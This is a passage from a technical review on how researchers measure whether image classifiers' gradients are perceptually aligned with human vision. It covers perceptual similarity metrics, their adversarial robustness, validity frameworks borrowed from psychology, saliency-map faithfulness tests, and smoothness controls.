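LPIPS is also sensitive to small shifts, though less so than pixel-based measures. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), Ghildyal and Liu showed 30 people pairs of pictures, 256 pixels wide, with one picture shifted slightly. When the shift was one pixel, people judged the two pictures to be the same 80.7% of the time, compared with 93.3% for identical pairs. Ghildyal and Liu then shifted both altered versions in BAPPS trials by one pixel. This changed which version LPIPS rated closer to the original in 2.8% of trials at 256 pixels and 6.8% at 64 pixels, compared with 12.3% for pixel-by-pixel distance at 64 pixels. They reduced LPIPS's rate at 64 pixels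 to 3.5% by redesigning the network's layers. This weakness is probably minor for gradient maps, because the gradient and the score come from the same photograph, so they roughly line up.

Adversarial changes are more damaging. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) found that imperceptible changes could reverse the ranking given by every metric they tested, including LPIPS, on BAPPS trials where all the participants had made the same choice. A standard network's gradient map isn't designed to fool LPIPS, but it is a magnified picture of the pattern that most affects that network, and such patterns often affect other networks too. AlexNet might therefore respond to structure in the map that people can't see.

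### Robust metrics

Researchers have used adversarial training to make similarity metrics harder to fool. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies it to LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) mathematically guarantees a limit on how much a small change to a picture can affect the distance. It learns from DreamSim, a newer metric that combines three networks. Croce and colleagues adversarially trained CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, on ImageNet without using human similarity judgments.

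They compared these metrics on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, a set of computer-generated pictures that differ in properties such as pose, colour, shape and number of objects. In the attacks, they changed each pixel value of the reference picture by up to 4/255. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
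| *R-LPIPS* | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| *LipSim*, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |

Robust CLIP is a promising replacement for AlexNet because it also matches human judgments better on unaltered pictures. DreamSim did better on NIGHTS without attacks, but it had been trained on human judgments from that dataset.

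Croce's group also started from a grey image and changed it until its CLIP features matched those of a chosen picture. The resulting images were recognisable with robust CLIP but were noise with ordinary CLIP. Matching the features of a gradient map in the same way could show which parts of the map the metric responds to.

The main objection still applies, because both datasets consist of photographs or realistic pictures. As with R-FID, a robust metric might also favour robust classifiers simply because their features resemble its own.

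### Distances built from scores

The information-estimation metric, which *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* introduces, requires no human judgments. It adds the same random noise to two pictures, computes the score at each, and measures how much the two scores differ. It then accumulates the squared differences over many noise levels:

$$\mathrm{IEM}(x_1,x_2)^2=\int_0^{\Gamma}\mathbb E\Big[\big\|\nabla\log p_\gamma(\gamma x_1+w_\gamma)-\nabla\log p_\gamma(\gamma x_2+w_\gamma)\big\|_2^2\Big]\,d\gamma.$$

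Here $w_\gamma$ is random noise with variance $\gamma$, and $p_\gamma$ is the probability density of noisy images at that $\gamma$. The image becomes clearer relative to the noise as $\gamma$ increases, and $\Gamma$ sets the finest level of detail included.

For normally distributed data with independent features and no upper limit on $\gamma$, the formula amounts to dividing each feature's difference by that feature's standard deviation. A change of 1 gives a distance of 0.1 in a feature with a standard deviation of 10, and a distance of 10 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1. Changes that rarely occur in natural images therefore produce larger distances.

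On three standard collections of rated photographs, this distance ranked distorted pictures about as well as leading metrics trained on human ratings. It did poorly on textures, and a variant that did well on textures did poorly on the photographs. Only a version that learned from human judgments did well on both. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* also notes that the distance takes much more computation than LPIPS, and that there is no general rule for choosing $\Gamma$.

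Using it to compare two gradient maps would face the same objection as LPIPS, because its denoising network was trained on photographs. A researcher could instead use it to measure the distance between a photograph and the same photograph after a small step along the gradient. For steps of equal length, unnatural changes such as speckle should produce larger distances than natural ones. This measure would resemble the fraction in the tangent space and have the same weakness, since a natural change unrelated to the category would also score well. A small step in the opposite direction would produce almost the same distance, so the measure would not detect a reversed sign either.

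### Recognising the category from the gradient map

*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Liu and JaJa, 2018) describes an earlier method that needs no reference directions. Liu and JaJa trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, and it reached 88.8% accuracy on test images. They then gave this classifier gradient maps from other networks and counted how often it predicted the correct category.

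With maps made from test images, it was right 26.8% of the time for an adversarially trained network and 30.3% for their own robust network, which had extra components meant to focus on the object. Guessing would give 10%. These maps were clipped at three standard deviations, but the ranking was the same without clipping (28.7% and 31.6%).

The maps evidently contain information about the category, but the test does not show that people could recognise the category from them. Liu and JaJa did not report a result for a standard network's maps, which look like noise to people. An ordinary classifier might still label many of those maps correctly by responding to structure that people can't see. It might also label an edge detector's outlines correctly, though they reveal nothing about the network under study.

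Their use of the loss gradient raises two further problems. Computing it requires the correct label, so some information about the answer could enter the map even when the network misclassifies the photograph. The loss gradient also points away from the correct category, so reversing its sign might change the results considerably.

### A human study that could validate LPIPS

Researchers could test whether LPIPS works on gradient maps by repeating the BAPPS experiment with such maps. For each photograph, they would compute the diffusion model's score and the gradients of several classifiers, from standard to extremely robust, and rescale them all the same way. A participant would see the score and two of the classifiers' gradient maps, and choose the map more similar to the score. Five people would judge each set, and a few sets would have obvious answers, to identify participants who weren't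 paying attention.

The instructions to participants would need examples. When Ghildyal and Liu asked people in a pilot for their study of shifts whether two pictures looked the same, they did not know whether to compare the objects or the fine detail.

The researchers would then calculate how often LPIPS agrees with people, and compare that rate with the rates for pixel-by-pixel distance and a network with random weights, and with human consistency on the same maps. They could not reuse the 82.6% human consistency figure from BAPPS, because people may agree much less when both maps look like noise. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error for LPIPS's agreement rate would be at most about three percentage points.

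Agreement alone doesn't measure how divided people are. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) converts a metric's distances into the probability that a person will choose each picture, then calculates how likely the votes were. If three out of five people choose the first map, the probability of that split is 35% under a metric that gave the map a 60% chance of being chosen, but only 2% under one that gave it a 95% chance.

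Many of the pairs should come from classifiers on either side of the peak that Srinivas's group found. If people also judged the maps of moderately robust classifiers to be closest to the score, the peak would not be an artefact of LPIPS. Other trials should include maps with reversed signs and maps rescaled by different rules, to show whether these changes affect people's judgements and LPIPS in the same way.

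A second task could show people only the gradient map and ask them to name the object, choosing from CIFAR-10's ten categories. This would test whether the maps mean something to people, which similarity to the score cannot show. If LPIPS predicted people's similarity choices well, but objects were no easier to name from maps closer to the score, the problem would be the use of the score as the reference, not LPIPS.

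## Whether the measures agree

Measures that all capture how meaningful a classifier's gradients are to people should rank the same classifiers in roughly the same order. Few researchers have checked whether they do. Researchers have usually computed one measure on their own set of models, so one paper's results rarely show how the same models would score on another paper's measure.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

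Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality tests, because nobody can observe honesty or courtesy directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed judging such tests by two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same property give correlated results. Discriminant validity means that a measure correlates less with measures of other properties than with other measures of the same property.

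Any test result depends partly on the property and partly on the method, so Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring at least two properties with at least two methods. They looked for four things:

- two methods of measuring the same property correlate clearly above zero;
- this correlation is higher than the one between different properties under different methods;
- it is also higher than the one between different properties under the same method;
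- the properties relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method one uses.

One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured several traits through classmates' ratings and through a word-association test. These are the correlations for two of the traits:

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | | |
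| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The two methods of measuring courtesy correlated at only 0.13, while the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The classmates had probably formed one overall impression of each child. A psychologist who saw only the 0.74 might have concluded that courtesy and honesty are nearly the same trait. The framework is still in use. Marsh et al. recently extended it and describe it as highly cited.

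Measures of gradients can also share a method. The Inception Score and FID both depend on the Inception network. Human ratings of gradient maps and LPIPS comparisons both depend on how a researcher turned the gradient into a picture. Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability (consistency) and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. The steering rate and the tangent-space fraction have almost nothing in common as methods, so agreement between them would be more persuasive than agreement between the Inception Score and FID.

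To test discriminant validity, the obvious properties to compare with alignment are robustness, accuracy and sparsity. Some correlation with robustness is expected, since researchers first noticed aligned gradients in robust models. But if a measure of alignment correlated almost perfectly with accuracy under attack, it would add nothing to that test, which is already standard.

### Which pairs researchers have compared

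The table below pairs up six measures: people's choices between gradient maps, the match with ClickMe importance maps, the steering rate, the FID of images made by gradient ascent, the tangent-space fraction, and LPIPS similarity to a diffusion model's score. A pair counts as compared if a study computed both measures on the same classifiers or maps.

| | Human choices | ClickMe match | Steering rate | FID | Tangent-space fraction |
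|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe match | None found | | | | |
| Steering rate | None found | None found | | | |
| FID | None found | None found | None found | | |
| Tangent-space fraction | Same preference in 69% of answers | None found | None found | None found | |
| LPIPS similarity to score | None found | None found | None found | None found | Indirect, rises and then falls |

Thirteen of the 15 pairs are empty. The 69% comes from the user study by Bordt and colleagues, in which students chose the more structured of two maps of a handwritten digit. If two measures are normally distributed and have a correlation of $r$, they rank a random pair of maps the same way with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, so 69% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, ignoring answers with no preference. This is respectable agreement, but it concerns different maps of the same digit and doesn't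 show whether people and the tangent-space fraction would rank different classifiers in the same order.

Srinivas and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10 networks is indirect because they measured sensitivity to noise instead of the tangent-space fraction itself. The least robust networks were more sensitive to noise outside the tangent space than inside it. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to noise outside the tangent space fell steadily, while the input gradients' LPIPS similarity to the score rose to a peak and then fell.

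Srinivas and colleagues concluded that the two measures correlate well. But a single correlation would be misleading, because its size and even its sign depend on which networks a researcher includes. Lower sensitivity to outside noise goes with greater similarity to the score among weakly and moderately robust networks, but with less similarity among networks more robust than those at the peak.

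Researchers have also compared some of these measures with close relatives or with other properties:

| Measures | Compared on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score and FID | Eight models listed by Yin and colleagues | Rank correlation of 0.81 between the two orders of quality |
| Tangent-space fraction and remove-and-retrain test | Gradient-based maps of digits | Same method best on both |
| Human ratings and removal of highlighted pixels | Standard and adversarially trained networks of Bhusal and colleagues | Ratings rose by about a point, removal results barely changed |
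| Match with the photograph and robustness | Seven ImageNet networks of Etmann and colleagues | Medians rose together, but no visible relationship across images |
| ClickMe match of attacks and size of attack needed | 283 ImageNet networks | Trade-off |

The remove-and-retrain test deletes the highest-ranked pixels in a map from the training images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall suggests that the pixels ranked highest were important. In the digit experiment by Bordt and colleagues, the gradient multiplied by the image had the highest tangent-space fraction and also did best on this test.

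Bordt and colleagues also ranked the pixels by the tangent space alone, without using any classifier's gradient, and this ranking beat every explanation method. The two measures may therefore agree because both favour pixels that vary from one digit to another, whether or not the network uses them, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of convergent validity. Bordt and colleagues pointed out that the tangent space would be a poor guide to importance if the pictures also contained irrelevant objects.

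The trade-off in the last row comes from Linsley and colleagues. Fooling their networks tended to take either large changes that missed the regions people had marked or small changes that matched those regions moderately well. Adversarially trained networks were partial exceptions. Fel, by contrast, reported a positive link between robustness and human-like explanations, particularly for networks designed so that their output can't change faster than their input. The relationship between the two seems to depend on the networks studied.

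### Mixing standard and robust models

A correlation across a mixed set of standard and robust models can be very high even if the two measures have nothing to do with each other within either group. Suppose there are equal numbers of both kinds of model, and that the group averages differ by $d$ within-group standard deviations on both measures. If the correlation within each group is $\rho$, the pooled correlation is

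$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\rho+d^2/4}{1+d^2/4}.$$

With $d=6$, each group's average lies 3 standard deviations from the overall average. The gap between the groups contributes a variance of 9, compared with 1 from the differences within them. If $\rho=0$, the pooled correlation is 0.9. If the measures tended to rank the models within each group in opposite orders, with $\rho=-0.5$, the pooled correlation would still be 0.85. Rank correlation doesn't solve the problem, because it is still 0.75 when the two groups are fully separated and the measures are unrelated within each group.

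A pooled correlation of 0.9 may therefore show only that both measures separate standard models from robust ones, a difference Tsipras and colleagues could see by looking at the maps. It is more useful to know whether the measures rank robust models in the same order, which requires calculating the correlation within that group.

Pooling different architectures can also create a negative correlation. In the data of Linsley and colleagues, vision transformers needed larger changes than convolutional networks did, and those changes matched the ClickMe maps less well. Pooling the two groups would produce a trade-off even if the size of the change and its match with human maps were unrelated within each architecture. This difference between architectures could account for some of the trade-off, and calculating the correlation separately for each one would show how much.

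### Noise that hides agreement

Random error has the opposite effect and makes related measures look unrelated. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its results that reflects real differences between models. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ and their errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.9 between them would be observed as about $0.9\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}$, or 0.57. A researcher who found 0.57 might conclude that the measures capture noticeably different properties, even though most of the gap between 0.57 and a perfect correlation comes from measurement noise.

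One can correct for this by repeating each measurement with different photographs, participants or training runs, estimating the reliabilities from how well the repeats agree, and dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$. Some correlations remain low after the correction. In the study of schoolchildren, the reliabilities for courtesy were 0.82 for the classmates' ratings and 0.28 for the word test, so the observed correlation of 0.13 rises only to 0.27.

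### Eleven training mixtures and six human benchmarks

A 2026 experiment by Jorge Chang Ortega and colleagues, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoids the problem of two separate groups by changing the training in small steps. The networks are energy-based classifiers, and training maximises

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,c\,\mathcal L_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_D.$$

Here $\mathcal L_D$ is the average of $\log p(y\mid x)$, which rewards correct classification, and $\mathcal L_G$ is the average of $\log p(x)$, which rewards a good description of what images look like. The factor $c$ rescales $\mathcal L_G$ so that neither term dominates. Training is purely discriminative at $\alpha=0$ and purely generative at $\alpha=1$. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the architecture fixed within each dataset.

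They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What they compared with people | Training images | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Distances between the network's activations for altered patches | ImageNet | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Predicted glossiness of 50 computer-generated surfaces | Computer-generated surfaces | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Probabilities assigned to CIFAR-10 categories | CIFAR-10 | 0.8 |
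| Altered photographs | Which pictures the network gets wrong | ImageNet | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape against texture | Choices when an object has another object's texture | ImageNet | 0.5–0.6 |
| ClickMe | Attribution maps | ImageNet | 0.3 |

No benchmark favoured purely discriminative or purely generative training. At $\alpha=0.6$, the network had the highest agreement with people's similarity choices and nearly matched the best discriminative baseline at predicting which changes people notice (57.5% compared with 58.4%). The uncertainty benchmark measures whether the network spreads its probabilities over the categories as people spread their answers, using more than 511,000 human judgments, about 51 for each CIFAR-10 test image. On ClickMe, maps were diffuse and fragmented at $\alpha=0$, concentrated on the object at 0.3, and lost focus again at higher values.

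The position of the peak for shape against texture depends on how the match with people is measured. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. The networks' preference for shape kept rising with $\alpha$, so judging by that preference alone would favour a value near the generative end. The researchers instead measured each network's distance from people on a plot that also includes accuracy, and found the best match at an $\alpha$ of 0.5–0.6.

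A peak somewhere in the middle of every benchmark does not mean that the benchmarks agree. Between $\alpha=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.8$, for example, more generative training worsens the match with ClickMe while improving the match with human uncertainty. To see how much this could matter, suppose that each result falls with the square of the distance from its peak. Across the 11 values of $\alpha$, these would be the correlations:

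| Benchmarks | Peaks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gloss and perceptual similarity | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.81 |
| ClickMe and perceptual similarity | 0.3 and 0.6 | −0.01 |
| ClickMe and uncertainty | 0.3 and 0.8 | −0.50 |

The real curves have other shapes, so these numbers are only an illustration. They show how three measures could all favour a mixture and still rank the 11 models very differently.

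Chang Ortega and colleagues similarly concluded that human alignment is not a single scalar property. They suggested that ClickMe peaks at a low $\alpha$ because people mark features that separate categories, and that uncertainty peaks at a high $\alpha$ because people hesitate over unusual images. They acknowledged forming this explanation after seeing the results and not testing it.

Only one of the six benchmarks, ClickMe, examines attribution maps, so the evidence about gradients is limited. The other five compare people with the network's answers or internal activations. The benchmarks also used three separately trained families of networks, and most results came from only two training runs per setting, so the exact positions of the peaks are uncertain.

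Even the ClickMe maps differ from ordinary input gradients, because the ImageNet networks receive a compressed code from an autoencoder instead of pixels. The researchers took the gradient with respect to this code and used the autoencoder's decoder to turn it into a change in pixels. Any change made this way lies in the tangent space that the decoder defines. The tangent-space fraction, measured with the same decoder, would therefore be 1 for all 11 models, however well or badly their maps matched the human ones.

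### Disagreement among tests of saliency maps

"Saliency map" is the general name for a map of which pixels matter to a classifier. Measures of these maps give some idea of how much agreement to expect. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined tests that all aim to measure fidelity, or how well a map reflects what the network uses. They applied the tests to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one standard network with 86% accuracy.

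One test replaces pixels from most to least important and records how far the predicted category's probability falls over 100 steps. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. A second test starts with the least important pixels, so the probability should fall slowly if the map is faithful. A third test replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's importance with the resulting fall in probability. The replacement colour was either the dataset's average or random.

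These are the rank correlations across images, with signs changed where necessary so that a positive number always means agreement about quality:

| Tests | Plain gradient | Gradient times image | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first, average and random colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| One pixel at a time, and most important first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| One pixel at a time, and least important first | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
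| Most important first, and least important first | −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.11 |

Two versions of the same test agreed fairly well, but different tests agreed weakly or gave opposite results. The opposite results probably arise because the tests partly measure how fragile the prediction is. If a network's confidence in a picture collapses when almost any pixels change, the map of that picture will score well when a test changes the most important pixels first and badly when a test changes the least important first.

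The edge detector's maps don't depend on the network, yet the two versions of the first test agreed almost as well on them (0.57) as on the gradient's maps (0.62). Much of the agreement may therefore reflect differences between pictures rather than the quality of the maps. Campbell and Fiske would call such agreement an effect of the method.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a test ranked the explanation methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every picture and 0 if the rankings are random. The results ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, depending on the test and its settings. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues cautioned that their results illustrate what can go wrong with one network and do not describe saliency tests in general. *Classification Metrics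 for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of their reliability tests to newer metrics, on the principle that a measure can't be valid unless it is reliable.

Low reliability for single pictures matters less when researchers compare averages. If one picture gives a reliability of $R$, the average over $n$ similar pictures has a reliability of

$$R_n=\frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}.$$

With $R=0.05$ and 1,000 photographs, this is 0.98. This kind of noise should therefore have little effect on a comparison of classifiers that averages each measure over that many photographs.

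Averaging over many images does not make different tests agree. Tomsett and colleagues averaged over 10,000 images, which made their results very precise, but the ranking of the methods still reversed between tests. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, the gradient times the image ranked first if the most important pixels were replaced first, and last if the least important were. Even the edge detector was among the best methods in the second test.

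### Agreement among measures of human likeness

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein et al., 2024) also found little agreement in a broader comparison across 80 networks. It used results from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares vision networks with recordings from primate brains and with human and monkey behaviour. The average correlation between pairs of measures was 0.198, and some correlations were negative.

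For 42 networks, they added the ClickMe match and a test of whether a network picks the same odd one out of three pictures as people do. The ClickMe match did not correlate significantly with any other measure, but this is limited evidence that the measures disagree. Because they tested many pairs of measures, they set the significance threshold at p < 0.0009, which requires a correlation of roughly 0.5 with 42 networks. A true correlation of 0.3 would usually have gone undetected.

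The choice of networks also limits the result. Thirteen were variants of one small network, MobileNetV2, and only two were robust ResNet50s of the kind used in research on perceptually aligned gradients. If most networks hardly differ in the property of interest, even good measures of it will correlate weakly. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) describes a related problem in comparisons with human brain scans. For most brain regions, several very different networks were effectively tied with the best one, so a ranking was weak evidence of which network was more brain-like.

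Averaging conflicting measures can hide the conflict. Brain-Score averages a network's results for brain recordings and for behaviour, and Ahlert and colleagues found that the behavioural results explained 95% of the variance in the overall result, compared with 33% for the brain recordings. The two networks with the best overall results ranked only 71st and 75th on brain recordings. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each network's ranks instead of its raw results, the new order correlated at only 0.47 with the original. Any combined measure of gradient alignment would also require choosing how to weigh, for example, an LPIPS result against a steering rate.

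On this evidence, two versions of one gradient measure might correlate at about 0.6 across images, while correlations of 0.3 or less between different measures would not be unusual. Telling such values apart across classifiers takes a large sample. With 42 networks, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.55, and narrowing the margin to 0.1 on either side would take around 320 networks. A sample of that size is realistic for automatic measures and for ClickMe, since Linsley and colleagues tested 283 networks. It is much harder to reach for the steering rate, which needs new human trials for every network. The main steering experiment covered four versions of one architecture.

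## What the measures capture

A gradient can be "perceptually aligned" in at least five senses. Researchers often switch between them without saying so, partly because adversarial training seems to improve gradients in most of them at once. To tell the senses apart, researchers need experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed.

### Five candidate properties

None of these statements follows from any other, and researchers could test each one separately:

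- Image-likeness: people who see only the gradient map can name the object more often than by guessing.
- Naturalness: a small step along the gradient leaves an image closer to the data manifold than a random step of the same length does.
- Shared reliance: hiding a given part of a photograph lowers the classifier's accuracy about as much as it lowers people's.
- Steering: after a change of a given length along the gradient, people report the target category more often than after other changes of that length, such as blending in another photograph.
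- Faithfulness: hiding the pixels with the largest gradient entries affects the classifier more than hiding the same number of pixels with the smallest entries.

| Property | Measures that bear on it | Measures that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Image-likeness | Naming objects from maps, human ratings, LPIPS similarity to a score | Steering rate, FID |
| Naturalness | Tangent-space fraction, FID of images made by gradient ascent | ClickMe match, removal of highlighted pixels |
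| Shared reliance | Recognition of partly hidden objects, ClickMe match | Tangent-space fraction, FID |
| Steering | Steering rate | Human ratings, ClickMe match |
| Faithfulness | Removal of highlighted pixels, randomising the weights | Human ratings, steering rate |

People can prefer a tidy gradient map without recognising anything in it, so their ratings are only indirect evidence that the map looks like an image. The map's overlap with people's ClickMe clicks is evidence that the classifier and people use the same features only if the map accurately shows what the classifier uses.

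Cosine similarity to a difference of diffusion scores does not exactly fit any of the five properties. It measures how closely a classifier responds to the information that separates the categories, some of which people may not use.

### Alignment and faithfulness

Faithfulness depends only on the map and the classifier, not on how people see the map. An edge detector's outlines look meaningful but are not faithful to any classifier. A map that looks like noise may accurately describe a standard network if the network relies on faint patterns that people can't see.

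An input gradient is the exact derivative of the class score, so it faithfully describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. It can miss the effect of larger changes. For example, if the score is the smaller of $x$ and 1, and the pixel value $x$ is 3, the derivative is 0, even though setting the pixel to 0 would cut the score from 1 to 0.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more. They adapted the remove-and-retrain test into a measure called DiffROAR, which works as follows:

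1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient entries.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracies: $\text{DiffROAR}(k)=A_{\text{top}}(k)-A_{\text{bottom}}(k)$.

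A positive result means the gradient ranks informative pixels above uninformative ones. Random rankings score zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on images with most pixels blacked out, so it might fail on them for that reason alone. When Shah and colleagues skipped retraining, the results were inconsistent across architectures.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-category version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. DiffROAR was positive for adversarially trained ResNets. The pattern was similar for three other architectures at $k=20$%, where DiffROAR was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training. Results for simpler networks varied more. A standard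 network trained on photographs of house numbers had positive results, and one trained on pictures of clothing did no better than random.

These experiments can't settle the matter, because nobody knows which pixels the original networks used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which they did know. Each picture has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the category, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every picture. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

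Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly. Blacking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so both kinds of network relied on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the square pattern, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures, an effect they called feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradient maps of standard networks trained on it highlighted only the digit.

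A simplified dataset from the same work helps explain why robust training prevents leakage. Each picture has ten pixels. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 depending on the category, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five pixels classifies every picture correctly, but its gradient is 1 for all five, whichever one holds the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network can have equal gradients on all five pixels and still be optimal by the criterion that standard training tends toward. The standard networks they trained behaved this way.

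Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by 0.35. Lowering all five pixels changes a sum of 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which flips the answer. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35 and adding up only the excess. A signal of 1 then contributes 0.65, or 0.30 after the worst attack, and the empty pixels contribute nothing. This classifier's gradient is zero except at the signal pixel. The robust networks that Shah and colleagues trained on this dataset also highlighted the signal pixel.

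The leaked gradient in BlockMNIST correctly shows that drawing part of a digit over the square pattern would probably change the class score. It misleads only a viewer who takes it to mean that the classifier used the pattern to reach its answer. Shah and colleagues made the same distinction.

DiffROAR has two weaknesses as a test of faithfulness. It assumes that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues acknowledged as its main limitation. The mask's shape could also reveal the category, because a frog-shaped set of black pixels is still recognisable as a frog.

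The digit experiment by Bordt and colleagues is an even clearer reason for caution, because the tangent space alone beat every explanation method. Retraining measures where a new network can find information about the category, but the original network may have used different information.

A remove-and-retrain result is much stronger evidence of faithfulness if the gradient outperforms rankings computed without the classifier. Shah and colleagues compared gradients with random rankings and with the single fixed ranking of a linear classifier. Neither comparison shows whether a robust network's gradient map outperforms a simple outline of the object.

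### Alignment and smoothness

A map is smooth if neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Blurring makes a map smoother by removing high spatial frequencies, which are patterns that change over a few pixels. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that robust networks rely more on low frequencies than standard ones do. Some measures of alignment might therefore give robust networks higher scores just because their gradients are smoother.

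Wolff and colleagues showed how much blur can affect the results of an open version of CLIP on a benchmark that compares networks with people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The pictures include distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes from 16 categories. Error consistency measures whether a network and a person get the same pictures wrong, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its surface has the texture of something else.

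| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, produced human-like results that researchers had attributed to its generative training. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues shrank or blurred CLIP's input without retraining it, and matched or came close to Imagen's shape bias and exceeded its error consistency. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* cites this result as a reason to vary the training objective while keeping everything else fixed.

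Blurring the input also blurs the gradient. If $B$ is an operation that blurs an image equally in opposite directions, the chain rule gives, apart from effects at the image's edges,

$$\nabla_x\big[f(Bx)\big]=B\,(\nabla f)(Bx).$$

The combined system's gradient is the original network's gradient, computed at the blurred picture and then blurred itself. Wolff and colleagues did not examine gradients, but their most human-like systems must have had smoother gradients than the original networks.

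Given their result, researchers studying gradient alignment should add a control: blur a standard network's gradients until they are as smooth as a robust network's, then repeat the measurement. If the difference between the networks disappears, the measure detected only smoothness.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) came close to running this control. They removed high frequencies from the gradients of a standard ResNet50 and measured faithfulness by adding and removing pixels in order of importance, without retraining. Filtering raised the faithfulness score from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradient maps and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. They chose how much to filter by maximising the same score on separate images, so some improvement was likely.

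Researchers have found that much of the fine pattern in gradients comes from the network's design. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, sends the gradient back through that one position and leaves the others at zero. This produces a checkerboard pattern, even in an untrained network. Part of the noise in a standard network's gradient map therefore doesn't reflect anything the network has learned.

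Measures of faithfulness can themselves be biased toward smooth or rough maps. Muzellec and colleagues used a second measure, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the class score with the importance of the hidden pixels. Filtering barely changed the correlation (0.40 before and 0.39 after). They attributed this to the measure's bias toward high frequencies, because even random maps scored better when they contained more fine detail.

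The control could matter a great deal for the tangent-space fraction. In the digit experiment by Bordt and colleagues, standard gradients had a fraction of 0.31, which means that about 10% of their squared length lay inside the tangent space. If a blur removed 80% of the squared length outside the tangent space and none inside it, the fraction would rise to $\sqrt{0.10/(0.10+0.18)}$, or about 0.60, close to the robust network's 0.68. A real blur would also remove some of the part inside, because pen strokes have sharp edges, so only an experiment can show how much of the gap would close.

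For the steering rate, researchers would need to blur the gradient at every step of gradient ascent. If the resulting photographs still did not change what people see, smoothness could not explain why robust networks steer people so well.

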